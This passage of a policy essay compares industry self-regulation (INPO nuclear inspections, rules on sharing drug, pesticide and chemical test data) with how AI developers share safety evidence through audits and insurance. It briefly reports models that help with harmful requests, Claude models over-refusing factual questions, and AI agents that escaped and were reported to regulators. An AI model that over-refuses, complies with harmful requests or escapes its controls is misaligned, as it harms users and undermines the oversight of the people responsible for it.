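The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked around 2010. About 20 inspectors examined each of 66 sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. Each inspection took five to six weeks, after which INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year,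 INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives privately and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down.

Bad grades also cost plants money, because the industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show they had equivalent oversight. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posed a stronger threat. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff slept on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

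American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and workers' radiation exposure has fallen. The oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit. These improvements are limited evidence of INPO's effect, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island.

INPO's inspectors came from outside the plant, and their findings had consequences for that particular plant. Responsible Care had neither feature at the time of the study. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation reduced competition between them, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most. Their emissions data give little support to the commission's view that pressure from the leading firms' executives had made Responsible Care work. In Tuck School of Business' *The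 Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance.

New reactor companies are a test of whether INPO can prevent free-riding by firms that haven't joined. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that, in April, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was taking part in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. The objection is reasonable because INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and many of the new companies have only designs on paper. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News, 2026, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor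 company to join INPO*).

In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 2026, however, the NRC's chairman defended plans to reduce inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the reduction applied equally to companies outside INPO, it would make free-riding worse by rewarding them with fewer inspections for a culture that other companies had paid to build.

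### Legal rights in test data

Legislators have tried several ways to reward a company for safety data that its competitors could use. The rules differ in how long a competitor has to wait and whether it has to pay.

| Data | Who may rely on it | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of a new drug (United States) | Normally only the original company for five years, then any generic maker | Nobody, because use is free once the period ends |
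| Safety tests of a pesticide (United States) | Competitors with permission for ten years, then any applicant that offers to pay, until 15 years after the owner submitted the data | The companies, or arbitrators if they can't agree |
| Safety tests of a chemical (European Union) | Companies that register the same substance | The companies, under rules on fair cost sharing |

The drug rule, known as data exclusivity, only stops a rival from using the original company's trials to get approval, whereas a patent can stop it from selling the drug. A rival with enough money can run its own trials while exclusivity lasts. But repeating trials is undesirable because some patients may have to take a placebo when doctors already know that the drug works.

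Companies dispute what counts as new. Shire's attention deficit drug Vyvanse turns into dextroamphetamine in the body, which doctors had already used for decades. A generic maker, Actavis, argued that Vyvanse didn't deserve the five years of protection the FDA had granted it, but a federal appeals court sided with the FDA in 2010. The reward can also be far larger than the cost of the evidence. In 2009 URL Pharma got three years of exclusivity for testing colchicine, an ancient gout remedy, in a trial with fewer than 200 gout patients. The price rose from about 9 cents a pill to nearly $5.

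The pesticide law shortens a company's monopoly on its data and requires competitors to pay for using the data during the rest of the period. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, a company may rely on a competitor's older data without permission if it has offered compensation. If the two can't agree on a price, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the newcomer refuses to take part in arbitration or doesn't pay, the data owner can ask the agency to cancel the newcomer's registration. The agency does not take part in the negotiations.

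The agency stays out of pricing because it once tried to calculate fair prices and failed. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), a federal district court quotes the head of the agency's pesticide office, who had told Congress in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it." Congress then gave the task to arbitrators and removed the word "reasonable" from the law, along with all other guidance on setting the amount.

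The case concerned a weedkiller ingredient called butylate. The arbitrators had ordered PPG to pay Stauffer $1,465,000, half of its direct testing costs, plus 15 cents for every pound PPG sold from 1983 to 1992. The per-pound charge would double the bill after sales of about 9.8 million pounds. PPG objected that it should pay only for the tests, not for the benefit of reaching the market early. The court replied that the arbitrators hadn't violated any legal standard, because the law didn't set one. Stauffer also objected to the award, arguing in a case before the U.S. Supreme Court that it was too low.

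PPG's formula is predictable, but it would discourage testing. Stauffer would have borne the whole cost if its product had failed. If a newcomer can wait for a success and then pay only half the cost of the tests, waiting is the better strategy. The arbitrators' formula addresses this problem but is less predictable. *Think Before You Cite*, a guide from the law firm Taft, warns that companies may not know what they will owe when they decide to rely on another company's data.

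The EU's chemicals law, REACH, puts more emphasis on avoiding repeated tests, especially on animals. Companies that register the same substance must make every effort to share the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. Under a 2016 regulation, a company pays only for information it must itself submit. Steptoe's *EU Commission publishes REACH data sharing regulation* explains that new agreements must list each item of data with its cost. If negotiations over animal studies fail, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can let the newcomer refer to the studies anyway.

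Most disputes have been about how the owner calculated its price. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* covers the agency's first 27 published decisions, 25 of them under REACH. Newcomers often complained that owners wouldn't break down the costs, charged the same price however much of the chemical a company handled, or raised the price every year without justification. Negotiations over one dye, Acid Orange 7, lasted from 2012 to 2017. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *BoA Issues Landmark Decision In Data Sharing Dispute*, the parties disagreed over issues including a surcharge of eight percentage points for each year. In a case before the ECHA Board of Appeal, the agency had found that an owner failed to itemise its administrative costs and tried to make a newcomer pay for data the newcomer didn't want.

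All three systems deal with a competitor that sells the same substance, so the data clearly apply to its product. With AI agents, a fair share of the cost of producing the evidence can be far more than the evidence is worth to the second firm. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs €20 per task, so that A spent €2 million monitoring its 100,000 tasks and B's half would be €1 million. In the earlier worst-case calculation, A's record saved B about 8,400 clean tests, worth €168,000. Even that figure assumed the hospital was 80% sure that B's agent was no worse than A's. An arbitrator for AI evidence should therefore start with the testing that the borrowed record replaces, and ask the regulator to decide how much testing that is.

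### What AI developers share and withhold

No comparable law covers AI developers. B can cite A's safety record for free once A publishes it, but if A keeps the details secret, it has a kind of exclusivity that never expires. Under the EU's Code of Practice, B needs detailed information about A's model to use that model as a safe reference model. This gives A some bargaining power, because it can refuse to share the information or charge for it.

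Developers do exchange some information about dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Members have a selfish reason to warn each other, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them. Companies outside the forum also benefit from fewer disasters, without sharing anything.

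OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and each published its results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on one test, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A competitor is a fairly credible tester because it has little reason to flatter, but two companies that test each other might both be lenient.

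This arrangement prevents free-riding fairly well. Each company paid for one set of tests and received another, and every result applied to a named model, so a third developer couldn't claim any of the results. But the testing was voluntary, so either company could stop at any time, and neither gave the other its weights or a full account of how it trained its models.

Companies withhold evidence that would help outsiders judge them, such as the monitoring examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report. Disclosure can also draw questions from regulators, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic reported their escaped agents and the European Commission questioned them. A developer that had a similar incident and kept quiet would have avoided the questions and could still have learned from the published accounts. Regulators can reduce this advantage by requiring every developer to report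 such incidents, and by treating companies that report promptly more leniently than those whose incidents come out later.

Copying INPO would be difficult. The oil spill commission worried that oil companies were too varied to cooperate as closely as nuclear operators, that inspectors might see a competitor's secrets, and that companies might face antitrust claims. These concerns apply at least as strongly to AI developers, who compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. An inspectorate could hire permanent staff and bar them from working for a competitor for some time afterwards, but it would then lose the exchange of experience that INPO gets from borrowing operators' employees.

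### Audits and insurance

An audit can tie a record to its owner if the auditor states exactly what the record covers. For A's clean year, this would include the agent's version, the hospitals, the dates, the number of tasks, and the rule for deciding which failures were serious. B could still say that agents like its own had worked safely for a year, but a buyer could ask for B's certificate and find that it covered only 300 tests.

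The audited company usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists has raised this objection to INPO, whose budget comes from the companies it inspects. It would help if an insurer or regulator chose the auditor and a levy on all developers covered the fee. In the five-firm example, the levy would in effect make each firm pay its €2 million.

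An insurer can then use the audited record to set premiums. Suppose it covers all five developers, and A could spend €500,000 on better checks that would cut its expected claims by €2 million. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, A's premium falls by only €400,000, which is less than the checks cost. If A's premium depends entirely on its own record, it falls by the full €2 million.

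Partial pooling gives a result in between. If the insurer puts a weight *Z* on A's own record, A's premium falls on average by

€2 million × *Z* + €400,000 × (1 − *Z*).

This is more than €500,000 once the weight *Z* is above about 6%. For a class that averages one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, where *k* was about 10,000, A reaches that weight after about 670 monitored tasks. An insurer can therefore give developers a reason to be careful without judging them mainly on their own records. With a smaller improvement or a more expensive check, the weight would have to be higher.

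Insurers have started to try this with AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. It will take years of claims to show whether such standards predict losses. Insurance also does little about the worst disasters, because if a developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe, its premium won't reflect the full risk. Premiums for American nuclear operators also leave out some of the risk, since the law limits their liability for an accident.

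### Copying the method instead of the record

B can take some things from A without free-riding on its evidence. If B copies A's permission check, B's agent may become safer, and B can test whether it has, whereas telling hospitals that similar agents have a good record makes B's agent no safer. B can also borrow A's test questions, as long as it runs them on its own agent and doesn't train on them. Developers can gather evidence about their own products with Petri, a tool Anthropic published in October 2025 for finding bad behaviour in models through simulated conversations.

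The case for encouraging this kind of copying is strong. A's permission check works no worse when B has one too, and patients at B's hospitals matter as much as those at A's. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the oil spill commission that "safety is not proprietary", and his company said it shared its best practices with others. INPO shares lessons systematically, posting useful ones from its inspections on a private website for the whole industry without naming the plant. Companies can learn from each other's mistakes this way, but each grade still applies only to the plant that earned it.

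The objection is that developing a method costs money, and a company may not bother if it can't keep its advantage. This is a reason to let companies patent expensive inventions or to fund the research publicly. It is a weaker reason for A to keep quiet about a flaw it has already found during its own work, since a warning would cost A almost nothing and might prevent harm to B's patients.

However, tying each record to its owner can make companies less willing to share methods. Suppose B has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost A €4 million in lost business, and A's permission check would prevent it. Giving B the design is worth €400,000 a year to A. If hospitals learn to judge every developer separately, B's accident no longer hurts A and may even send it customers, so A has a reason to keep the design to itself. INPO largely avoids this problem because the public doesn't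 see the grades, so an accident at a badly run nuclear plant could still close a well-run one as well, even though the well-run plant gets a lower premium for its own record.
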